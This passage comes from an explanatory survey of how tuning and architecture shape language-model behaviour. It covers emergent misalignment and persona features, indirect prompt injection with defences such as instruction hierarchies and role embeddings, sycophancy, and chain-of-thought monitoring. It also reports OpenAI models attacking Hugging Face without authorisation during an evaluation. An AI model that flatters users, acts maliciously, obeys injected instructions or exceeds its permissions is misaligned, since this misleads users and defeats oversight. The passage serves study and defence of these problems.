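| ORPO | Worse | 2.12 | 5.41 |

In crosscoder comparisons, every method appeared to keep most of the starting model's features but alter them differently. DPO rotated many of the shared features, while ORPO weakened them. The pattern differed in the third model, SmolLM3, where the counterpart of a feature that ORPO had weakened in Llama and Qwen stayed at about its original strength.

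The internal differences don't predict the quality of the answers. KTO made preferences easiest to read from the vectors but didn't improve the answers, while DPO made preferences harder to read and slightly improved the answers. Judging by its scores, ORPO's training appears to have gone wrong, so its weakened features may be the result of general damage. Sinha and colleagues describe their analysis as diagnostic, not causal, because they did no patching.

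Two design choices limit what the comparison can show about base models. All three models were already instruction-tuned, so earlier tuning may have created or reshaped the features. Training also updated only LoRA adapters on the attention matrices. The feed-forward weights, where the toxicity studies found their effects, stayed frozen, so these runs could change the inputs to feed-forward units but not the direction each unit adds to the residual stream. Full tuning may have quite different effects.

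### Emergent misalignment

A feature that the model uses in many situations can also spread the effects of narrow training. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that this happened in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone doesn't explain it.

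Emergent misalignment was found in models trained on supervised demonstrations, not preference judgments, but *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also reports it after reinforcement learning on reasoning models, and in models without safety training. The paper traces the effect to a "toxic persona" feature, found with a sparse autoencoder trained on the GPT-4o base model. In the pretraining data, this feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering the original model toward this feature produces misaligned answers.

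In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening one of them made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering could also return misaligned models to nearly their original behaviour. The researchers searched a million web documents for texts related to these features and found many stories about villains and domination.

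Features the base model had already learned would explain why training on insecure code also leads to bad answers on other subjects. A feature for a malicious speaker raises the probability of bad answers on every subject. If strengthening it lowers the loss on the insecure code, gradient descent strengthens it, and nothing in the training data penalises the effect on other subjects. To become malicious only about code, the network would also have to learn to limit the feature's effect to code. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites follow-up work which argues that training finds it easier to make the model malicious on every subject.

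Nadaf tested this account by intervening during training. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct identical answers after two instructions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. The differences between the resulting vectors gave a small set of directions for each of four subjects, and these sets overlapped far more than expected by chance.

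When Nadaf removed the directions from the residual stream throughout harmful fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding Nadaf's directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. However, the model fine-tuned without these directions also failed to learn the narrow harmful behaviour, so the intervention may have blocked bad characters in general. The experiment used a single model that had already been instruction-tuned, so it can't show that the directions came from pretraining.

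Another study gives some support for an earlier origin. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a pretrained model's internal vectors for a question before any harmful fine-tuning, and found that these vectors help predict how misaligned the model's answer will be afterwards.

Harmful fine-tuning also seems to leave other features in place. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a version of Llama-3.3-70B that gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time after training on risky financial advice. Steering it with an honesty direction from the original model cut that rate to between 20.8% and 24.2%, and made it more honest on a standard test than the original.

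The size of emergent misalignment is less certain than its existence. In Nadaf's runs, training on insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, while training on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, the reverse of the original result. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately, but that most of the apparent improvement came from a difference in answer length between the datasets. It also finds only limited evidence for stable internal signs of the effect. Features the base model had already learned probably account for much of emergent misalignment, but how often it appears depends heavily on details of the data and the evaluation.

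### Does tuning hide behaviours or remove them?

Many researchers describe preference tuning as a mask over abilities that remain in the model. The revived toxic units and the persona directions support this. Nadaf tried to delete those directions from the weights of an already misaligned model, but the behaviour returned at the same strength of steering as before. About 97% of the signal reappeared inside the directions that the edit was meant to clear.

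Further training can teach almost any behaviour to a model that never had it, so a behaviour's return doesn't prove that it was hidden in the model. A fair test has to compare how easily the behaviour returns with how easily a model without it would learn it. The kind of further training matters too. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) proposes two tests. One retrains the model on the data that caused the behaviour, as an attacker might, and the other gives it ordinary training on reasoning tasks, as developers do all the time.

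Ordinary training doesn't always bring the old behaviour back. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes models with different pretraining data that were all post-trained, then trained further on multiple-choice questions and Python code. Their misalignment stayed at about its post-training level rather than returning to its level at the end of pretraining. This is evidence against a general drift back towards the base model, but it doesn't show that the old behaviour was gone, because nobody tried to revive it.

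Filtering the pretraining data gives a clearer case of missing knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) compares 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on filtered and unfiltered data, and attributes its best resistance to tampering to a strong filter combined with two safeguards added later. According to *DETER* (2026), filtering out text related to biological threats can withstand extensive fine-tuning meant to restore that knowledge. This supports part of the masking claim, because knowledge a model never learned is harder to restore than behaviour that tuning has suppressed. It also shows that the transformer does not force a model to keep every dangerous ability.

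Developers can also remove something a model has learned if they plan for this from the start. *DETER* describes selective gradient masking, which lets text on a chosen subject update only certain parameters. Deleting those parameters removes most of what the model learned about the subject. The method resists adversarial fine-tuning and can work better than filtering when the labels are unreliable. Preference tuning usually can't isolate a subject this way, because it starts from a network in which every subject has shaped the same weights. *DETER* also reports that, under stronger fine-tuning settings, earlier methods proved substantially less durable than claimed, so behaviour described as removed can often be restored with more effort.

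The masking claim is therefore fairly well supported for ordinary preference tuning, but it isn't a law about transformers. Removing a feature completely isn't always desirable. A model that filters abusive comments needs to represent insults to recognise them, and one that writes fiction needs to represent villains. For features like these, developers may have to settle for controlling when the model uses them.

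## Behaviour that depends on the context

Whether a tuned model uses a feature it has learned, such as one for insults, depends on the rest of the text it is processing. Preference tuning adjusts a single function rather than giving the model a list of rules to look up. The function's input is the whole text so far, including the instructions, the conversation, any documents and any part of the answer already written.

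Suppose a model either refuses or complies, and several features of the text contribute to the refusal logit minus the compliance logit. A request that looks harmful adds 3, which gives a refusal a probability of 0.95. If the surrounding text suggests a legitimate purpose and subtracts 4, the probability falls to 0.27 with the same parameters. Training only adjusted the contributions until their sums gave the preferred answers on the training prompts. It didn't store a rule such as "refuse unless the purpose is legitimate" in the parameters. A prompt unlike any of the training prompts also produces a sum, but nobody has checked whether it leads to a good answer.

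*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, 2023) proved that, under certain assumptions, some prompts can bring back any behaviour that tuning has made rarer but not removed. The proof treats the model as a mixture of a well-behaved and a badly behaved source of text, assumes the two sources write differently enough to tell apart, and allows prompts of any length. The main reply is that real systems limit prompt length and can check answers with separate software, so a prompt that exists in theory may not matter in practice. The mixture assumption also requires more than softmax giving every answer a positive probability, and a real transformer may not satisfy it.

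### Learning from the prompt

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt and apply it without any change to its parameters. The base models that Lin and colleagues tested used it to answer like assistants when their prompt contained some instructions and three examples.

Researchers understand one mechanism behind it fairly well. Suppose a text introduces an invented person called Mira Kovac, and the name "Mira" appears again 500 words later. If each name is one token, two attention heads in different layers can predict "Kovac":

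1. At the first "Kovac", a head in an earlier layer puts most of its weight on the previous position. It adds information to the residual stream that the preceding token was "Mira".
2. At the second "Mira", a head in a later layer looks for positions that follow an earlier "Mira". The key at "Kovac" now contains that information, so it matches the query. The head copies from that position and raises the logit of "Kovac".

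The head in the second step is an induction head. The mechanism needs two layers, because the key at "Kovac" must contain information about the preceding token before the later head compares it with the query. It works for names that never occurred in training, since the heads match and copy whatever tokens are in the context.

Olsson and colleagues claimed more broadly in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning beyond literal repetition. Later experiments support this most clearly for simple patterns. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which models had to learn to predict artificial token sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance, while removing the same number of other heads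 made little difference. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance, so it must have had some other way to learn the sequences.

The original account is also incomplete because it covers only attention heads, not the feed-forward layers, as *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) points out. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied how induction heads form in a simplified network. The training time needed for one to appear grew with the square of the context length, so doubling the length of the training texts would roughly quadruple that time.

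Induction heads match tokens by content, so they work the same way whether a pattern comes from the developer's instructions or from a stranger's web page.

### One sequence for every source

An assistant receives text from several sources. The company that runs it writes a system prompt with general instructions, the user writes messages, and tools return search results, web pages or emails. Software joins all of this into one sequence of tokens. In Llama 3's chat format, each message starts with a header that gives its role, such as "system" or "user". Special tokens enclose the header, and another marks the end of the message.

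The word "delete" has the same embedding in a system prompt and in an email from a stranger, because a token's embedding doesn't depend on its source. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) notes that position encodings don't help much, because they show where a token is in the sequence and not who wrote it. The network has to infer the source from the markers around the text and from the wording, and training has to teach it how the source should affect its output.

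A model may follow an instruction that someone has hidden in a document it was only meant to summarise. This attack is called indirect prompt injection. The causal mask provides limited protection. Later text can't change the vectors at the system prompt's positions, because the system prompt comes first, but it can draw attention away from them when the model writes its answer.

Separating instructions from data is also hard because the same message can be either. Suppose an email asks for the details of a project, and the system prompt forbids sharing them outside the organisation. If the user wants a summary of the email, the request is data for the model to report. If the user asks the model to deal with the email, the request becomes an instruction that conflicts with the system prompt. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) uses a similar example to argue that no message is an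 instruction or data in itself.

### Training an instruction hierarchy

An instruction hierarchy ranks the sources, so that the model has a rule for resolving conflicts. OpenAI's order is system, developer, user and tool, where the developer is whoever builds an application on the model. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the rule precisely. Let $B_0$ be the set of all possible answers and $C_i$ the set that satisfies the instructions from source $i$, starting with the highest-ranked source. Then

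$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if the two sets overlap} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for an answer in French, the model can follow both instructions, so it should answer in French without revealing the PIN. If the user asks for the PIN, the instructions conflict, and the model should ignore the request. This rule makes most sense when applied to each instruction separately. If a user asks for a joke and the PIN in one message, the model can still tell the joke while withholding the PIN.

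Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini to follow this hierarchy with reinforcement learning. Each task has a simple high-priority instruction, such as including a certain word, and a program that checks whether the answer complies. A second model writes lower-priority messages meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the instruction, then tests them on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revises them, so the attacks get harder as training proceeds. Some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, and a refusal counts as a failure, so GPT-5-Mini can't succeed by refusing everything.

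The share of answers that respected the hierarchy rose from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 benchmarks, and from 63.8% to 88.2% when people adapted their attacks to the model. Science and mathematics scores stayed about the same. However, a measure of user preference fell from 0.46 to 0.40, and the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary chats fell from 71% to 66%.

These are large gains, but an 88.2% success rate is not enough for security. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have a 72% chance of succeeding at least once.

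Training for a few fixed roles may also not carry over to more complicated hierarchies. According to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), models learn to work with a fixed set of fewer than five privilege levels, and it is unclear whether they can generalise to arbitrarily many.

Training on instruction conflicts transfers to new roles to some extent. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025), Qwen3-8B handled conflicts involving tool messages correctly in 4.4% of cases when it answered directly, and in 26.6% when it reasoned in writing first. A prompt explaining the hierarchy raised this to 33.3%. Reinforcement learning on other kinds of conflict raised it to 38.7%, although the training data contained no tool messages.

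### Marking the source of every token

Some researchers have changed the architecture so that every token has a label for its source. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, add a learned vector to each token's embedding:

$$e = E_{\text{token}}[x] + E_{\text{role}}[h]$$

Here $x$ is the token and $h$ is its role (system, user, data or output). Because the source of each piece of text is already known, the application can assign the roles before the model starts. With vectors of 4,096 numbers, the four roles need only 16,384 new parameters. Wu and colleagues argue that ordinary markers are too few to keep the signal strong throughout a long text, and that attackers can imitate them.

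The method was tested on a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters. The table shows the average percentage of prompt injections that each version of the model resisted. Some versions were trained only on ordinary requests, and others were also trained on examples of injected instructions that they should ignore.

| Training data | Place of the injected text | Markers only | With role vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
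| Ordinary requests | End of the document | 50.6 | 66.4 |
| Ordinary requests | Beginning and end | 50.7 | 61.1 |
| With injection examples | End of the document | 99.2 | 99.8 |
| With injection examples | Beginning and end | 82.9 | 90.3 |

The role vectors helped in every row, but the training data made a much bigger difference. The injection examples nearly eliminated familiar attacks, but protection weakened when the injected text also appeared at the beginning. The model had probably learned to ignore injected instructions, but also something about where they usually occur. The role vectors restored part of the lost protection. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives only limited protection against attackers who adapt to it.

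*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed rotation instead of a learned vector. It divides the embedding of each data token into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by 90 degrees, so (0.3, 0.1) becomes (−0.1, 0.3). The embedding of "delete" in a document is then perpendicular to its embedding in an instruction. The rotation adds no parameters, but the model needs some fine-tuning to adapt to it.

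The researchers fine-tuned six base models on about 52,000 ordinary requests, with no examples of attacks. To measure separation, they placed an unrelated instruction among the instructions or in the data. A model scored well if it followed the instruction in the first case but not in the second. Models with the rotation scored 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than models that had only markers and an explanatory prompt. On four tests of indirect prompt injection, the average success rate of attacks fell from 14.7% to 4.9%, from 15.3% to 8.8%, from 45.6% to 28.1% and from 45% to 36%.

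The training data were the same, so the architecture must have caused these gains. A further experiment suggests that the embeddings were responsible. When Zverev and colleagues gave injected instructions the unrotated embeddings of ordinary instructions, the model followed them almost twice as often.

But they found almost no average benefit from Wu and colleagues' role vectors. With either method, a linear probe could separate instructions from data perfectly just after the embedding step, but the role vectors' advantage over an ordinary model disappeared in later layers. The two studies used different training data and mostly different models, and the comparison models in the later study may have been harder to beat. The usefulness of role vectors is therefore still uncertain. The evidence for the rotation is better, but it covers only single exchanges with models of up to 13 billion parameters.

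A label on the embedding gives the network information about the source but doesn't force the network to act on it. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, go further and change the attention scores. They combine role vectors with a learned number $B$ that depends on the roles of the two positions:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + B_{r_i, r_j}$$

Here $r_i$ is the role of the position that is reading, and $r_j$ is the role of the position it reads from. The number starts strongly negative when user or assistant text reads from untrusted text, and at zero otherwise. A value of −5 would make an untrusted token's weight 148 times smaller relative to the others. The paper reports attack success rates close to zero on four sets of tests, with answers about as good as the original model's.

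These results probably overstate how well the method would work in a real application. In the training examples, the injected sentence had the untrusted label but the document around it had a trusted one. An application can detect that a web page came from outside, but not which of its sentences an attacker wrote. If it labels the whole page untrusted, the penalty also makes the legitimate content harder to use.

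Developers can combine labels with preference tuning. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a design with role vectors, special markers and a variant of DPO for five levels of authority. Some of its training pairs teach the model to follow harmless instructions from lower levels, which should reduce needless refusals.

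### Attention in long texts

Even an instruction with the right label can lose influence as the text gets longer, because attention weights have to sum to 1. Suppose one token's score is 5 higher than all the others, which are equal. Among $n$ tokens, its weight is

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + (n-1)}$$

The token's attention weight is 0.60 among 100 tokens and about 0.015 among 10,000. The token matches the query equally well in both cases, but attention is shared among a hundred times as many tokens in the second. Researchers call this attention dilution.

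A head can make up for dilution with a larger score gap. To keep a weight of 0.60, the gap has to grow from 5 to 9.6 at 10,000 tokens and to 14.2 at a million. The required gap grows with the logarithm of the length, by about 4.6 for each hundredfold increase. Training can produce such gaps, but training on short texts does little to encourage them. A model may therefore accept a million tokens without using them all reliably. Tan and colleagues likewise caution that a long context window doesn't guarantee reliable use.

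In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured dilution in a model with 0.6 billion parameters. They trained it to pick the document that answers a question from a collection of 256, then tested it on up to 10,000 documents, or about a million tokens. In the layer where the model's choice first became clear, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 with 500 documents to 0.01 with 10,000. The output as a whole shrank by only about a third, so later layers received a signal of similar strength, almost all of it from irrelevant documents. Accuracy fell from 95.8% to 0.2%.

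Distance within the text can't explain this, because the researchers restarted the position count for every document and always gave the question the same position. Dilution is one cause, but the larger collection also contained many more documents that nearly matched. As a result, even a conventional search system, which compares the question with each document separately, fell from 95.5% to 20.2%. Google's Gemini-3-flash, without any training on this task, fell from 95.0% to 16.2%. Much of its decline may therefore come from the difficulty of the task.

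One remedy multiplies all the scores by $s \ln n$, where $s$ is a constant and $n$ is the number of competing tokens, so the gaps between scores grow with $n$. If $s$ is 0.43 and the best token's score originally leads the others by 3, its weight is 0.79 among 100 tokens and 0.94 among 10,000. If the original lead is below about 2.3, the weight still falls as the text grows. In Gollapudi and colleagues' test, which used the number of documents as $n$, this remedy raised accuracy on 10,000 documents from 0.2% to about 17%. Another remedy restricted the later layers to the 256 most promising documents, much as sparse attention does, and reached 18.8%. The two together reached about 20%, close to the search system's accuracy.

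Researchers disagree about how fast the scores should grow, with proposals ranging from $\sqrt{\log n}$ to $(\log n)^2$. In *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, Hayase and Karakida (2026) explain the disagreement by showing that the right rate depends on how many competing tokens have scores close to the highest one. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) instead replaces softmax with a function that can give weak matches a weight of exactly zero, so adding more of them doesn't reduce the weight of the strong ones.

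Dilution also affects instructions at the start of a conversation. If attention scores are similar on average, a 200-token system prompt gets 20% of the attention in a text of 1,000 tokens and 1% in a text of 20,000. *LaPA$^2$* (2025) measured a model's attention to a fixed prefix during the generation of long texts and found that this attention fell roughly in this way. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that attention in long texts also depends on position, often settling on the most recent part unless an obvious keyword directs it further back.

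A model may still follow an instruction that receives a smaller share of attention. One head with a large score gap may be enough to retrieve the instruction, and positions in between can pass its content on. Still, the measurements give developers a reason to test whether a model follows its instructions late in a conversation as well as in its first answer.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, for example by agreeing with a false claim. It requires both a context that reveals the user's opinion and training on preference data that rewards agreement with it.

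Suppose a reference model gives the correct answer to a question a probability of 0.8 and a wrong answer 0.2. The reward model scores correct answers 0.3 points higher, and answers that agree with the user 0.5 points higher. At $\beta = 0.2$, the optimal policy gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95 if the user has no opinion. If the user has already suggested the wrong answer, the probability falls to 0.60, even if the suggestion has no effect on the reference model. A test without stated opinions would show only that tuning had made the model more accurate.

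In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five leading assistants they tested, across four kinds of writing task. They also found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose in human preference data. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

Sycophancy persisted in later models. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. The company later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signal that limited sycophancy.

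Sycophancy is harder to correct than a preference for long answers. Fein and colleagues applied a simple correction to reward models that worked for length but not for agreement with the user. Unlike length, which is a property of the answer alone, sycophancy depends on how the answer, the user's claim and the truth relate. Training pairs could teach a model to distinguish sycophancy from justified agreement if they included both true and false claims from users and always marked the correct answer as better. RLVR can avoid rewarding agreement for its own sake where a program can check the answer, but no such program exists for feedback on a poem or career advice.

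Blocking attention to the user's opinions would remove the information that makes sycophancy possible, such as a user's mistaken belief about history, but it would also make the assistant less useful. For example, the assistant couldn't take account of a user being vegetarian when she asks for a recipe.

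## Computation per token and written reasoning

A transformer passes its context through the same number of layers before writing each token, however long the context is. Researchers call this number the model's depth. MiniMax-M2 has 62 layers and Kimi K3 has 93, and Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* puts current frontier models at probably around 100. According to Hashim's *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026), even these models can't solve a complex problem in a single pass.

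Preference tuning changes the weights in a model's layers but can't add layers, so it doesn't raise the limit on computation per token. It can, however, change how much the model writes before it answers, and writing more tokens allows more computation in total.

### What a fixed number of layers rules out

In some calculations, each step depends on the result of the one before. Suppose five balls of different colours lie under five cups, and a prompt lists swaps such as "swap cups 2 and 5". The question is which ball ends up under cup 1. A person would follow the swaps in order.

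A transformer can combine the swaps in pairs, so it doesn't need a separate layer for each one. In the first round, it merges swaps 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement, swaps 3 and 4 into another, and so on, in parallel. Each later round merges the previous round's results in pairs, so ten rounds are enough for 1,024 swaps. If each round took four layers, a 60-layer model would have room for 15 rounds, which cover 32,768 swaps. This method would fail on a longer list. The extra positions in a longer prompt don't help, because the model processes them in parallel and the path from the first layer to the logits still has only 60 layers.

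In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved a general version of this limit, showing that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are problems that can be solved by circuits of simple gates, each of which compares the number of its inputs that are 1 with a threshold. As the input gets longer, the number of gates may grow no faster than some fixed power of the input length, and the longest path through the circuit must not grow at all. A transformer fits this description because it has a fixed number of layers, and a circuit can add up numbers from any number of positions in a constant number of steps.

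Following the cups is an example of simulating a finite-state machine, which is always in one of a fixed number of states and changes state with each input symbol. This machine has 120 states, one for each arrangement of the five balls. Most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ circuits can't solve this problem for lists of every length, but nobody has proved it. They also believe, without proof, that these circuits can't determine whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets.

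The proof assumes that the numbers inside the network have at most about $\log n$ bits for an input of $n$ tokens, or about 20 bits for a million tokens. Earlier proofs that transformers can compute anything allowed infinite precision. The exact precision limit hardly matters, since *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than anyone could use in practice. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results for transformers without written reasoning place them inside TC⁰.

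Two other conditions matter more in practice. The theorem concerns exact answers, so it doesn't rule out a model that is usually right. It also applies only to inputs that are long enough, so a large model may still handle every list of swaps that anyone actually gives it.

Training cannot remove the bound, because it holds for every possible setting of the parameters. Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the bound to the same parallel processing that makes transformers fast to train. They suggest, more speculatively, that any equally parallel architecture would have similar limits.

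### Written tokens as extra steps

Within a standard decoder, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. A vector computed at layer 40, for example, can influence layers 41 and above, at its own position and at later ones. Information from the top layer can reach the first layer only through the sampled token, whose embedding becomes the next input.

Each written token passes little information to the next step. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, one token can carry at most 15.6 bits, while a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers takes up 65,536 bits. Even so, writing tokens before the answer makes much longer calculations possible. When a 60-layer model answers immediately, the calculation from prompt to answer runs through at most 60 layers in a row. If the model writes 1,000 tokens first, the longest chain has about 60,000 layers, although the calculation has to pass through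 a single token after every 60.

This works only if the tokens contain results. A thousand dots would give the model more positions to work with in parallel, but no extra depth, because the dots are the same whatever the model has calculated. In the cup problem, the model can write the new order of the balls after every swap. Each new line depends only on the previous line and one swap, so computing it takes few layers. For 1,000 swaps, the model needs to write about 5,000 tokens.

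In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much a given number of written steps adds to what a transformer can compute. The table omits constant factors.

| Written steps for an input of $n$ tokens | If $n$ is 1,000 | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| $\log n$ | 10 | At most slightly more, and still not routes through one-way streets |
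| $n$ | 1,000 | Any finite-state machine, including the cups |
| $n^2$ | 1,000,000 | Routes through one-way streets as well |
| Any fixed power of $n$ | | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The central part of the proof shows that a transformer can simulate $t$ steps of a Turing machine by writing $t$ tokens. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, and it reads and writes symbols on tapes. Each token records one step of the machine, and the transformer uses attention to look up what the machine last wrote at its current position on each tape.

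The positive results show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. They also assume idealised attention and small changes to the causal mask and normalisation. The negative results don't need those changes, but they depend on unproved conjectures. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete reasoning problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help, and they consider the largest numbers of steps impractical for big models.

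In preference tuning, rewarding brevity can also reduce the computation available to the model. If a developer penalises every token, including the reasoning, the model may become unable to solve problems that it could solve with the same parameters and more reasoning tokens.

### How checking answers lengthens the reasoning

Developers train models to write long reasoning mainly with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In the usual setup, a program gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. For mathematics, the program compares the answer with a known solution, and for code it runs tests.

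Training changes the written reasoning even though the program doesn't score it. Suppose a model answers a type of problem directly 90% of the time and is right in 20% of those cases. The other 10% of the time, it works through the problem in writing and is right in 60% of cases. The average reward is 0.24, so written solutions score 0.36 above average and direct answers 0.04 below. Training therefore makes written solutions more common. It also favours solutions that check a result or try a second method, if those are right more often.

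DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, made the approach widely known. For an experimental version, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without demonstrations. During training, the model's answers became much longer and more often included checks of earlier work and changes of approach. Some of the extra length may have come from the length bias in the original version of GRPO.

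OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, also learned to reason through reinforcement learning. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the effects in similar terms, with the model learning to refine its thinking, try different strategies and recognise mistakes.

### Does RLVR create new abilities?

A model that is right more often on its first attempt hasn't necessarily learned to solve anything new. Researchers test for new abilities with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its expected pass@k on that problem is

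$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a test has two problems. A base model solves the first problem in 20% of attempts and the second in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

| | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 11% | 54% | 99.7% |
| Trained model | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model is four times as accurate on a single attempt, but with enough attempts the base model solves more problems.

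Yue, Chen and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning (*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, 2025). They compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after RLVR. The trained models did better at small $k$, but the starting models overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at $k = 128$. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5, while pass@256 fell.

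A base model might have guessed some of the answers, so the researchers read its reasoning on the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one solution had correct reasoning throughout. The coding results are also unlikely to be lucky guesses, because a program has to pass every test.

Lower diversity explains only part of the narrowing. Yue and colleagues raised the randomness of a trained model's sampling until its entropy matched the base model's, but it still solved fewer problems than the base model at large $k$. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, although the penalty might be expected to preserve variety. Six reinforcement learning algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, gave similar results.

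Distillation, which trains one model on the written reasoning of a stronger one, had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning beat its base model at every $k$. This is unsurprising, since demonstrations can teach a model solutions it would otherwise almost never sample.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the reasoning ability of current RLVR models is bounded by that of their base models, but they left open whether much longer training would change this. ProRL, a 2025 Nvidia project, trained a small model for longer and on a wider range of tasks, and reported success on some tasks that the base model failed in every attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (2026) makes a similar claim for training with a curriculum, which usually moves from easier problems to harder ones. This is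 plausible because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every sampled answer fails, and practice on easier problems can make the first success more likely.

Another 2025 experiment, *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether models can learn to combine skills. The researchers taught a model some invented operations on text, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for applying two of them in a row. The model could then apply longer sequences of operations than it had practised. Ordinary next-token training on the same data didn't have this effect.

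These findings may conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It completes the solution about once in a million attempts, so even 1,000 samples would almost certainly all fail. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model completes the solution 36% of the time. Training has only made existing steps more reliable, but in practice the model can now solve a problem it couldn't solve before. Whether this counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition.

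Pass@k can't settle that question by itself. Softmax gives every answer a positive probability, so any model would solve every problem with enough attempts, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. Their claim is about realistic numbers of attempts, up to about a thousand. They also found that the trained model's solutions were as likely under the base model as the base model's own more typical answers, but that test used only two problems, with 16 answers from each model.

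A more decisive test would use problems written after the base model's training, with answers that are hard to guess. It would track pass@k at large $k$ throughout a long training run, and estimate how many attempts the base model would need for each problem that only the trained model solved. If the base model needed 5,000 attempts, that would suggest training had made an existing ability more reliable, but if it needed $10^{15}$, the ability could fairly be called new. Experiments with invented skills are also useful, because the researchers know what the model had learned beforehand.

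Neither side's results affect the TC⁰ bound. The base and trained models have the same number of layers, so any new ability to carry out long calculations must come from how the trained model uses its layers and written tokens.

### What the reasoning reveals

If a problem needs more dependent steps than the layers allow, the model has to pass some intermediate results through the tokens it writes. Someone who reads those tokens may then learn how the model reached its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls this a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety, because a person or another model can check the reasoning for signs of planned misbehaviour. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites earlier findings that written reasoning becomes necessary to the computation when tasks are hard enough.

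Monitoring models' written reasoning has already been useful. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face without authorisation during an evaluation. Much of what is known about the incident comes from the models' written reasoning, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*.

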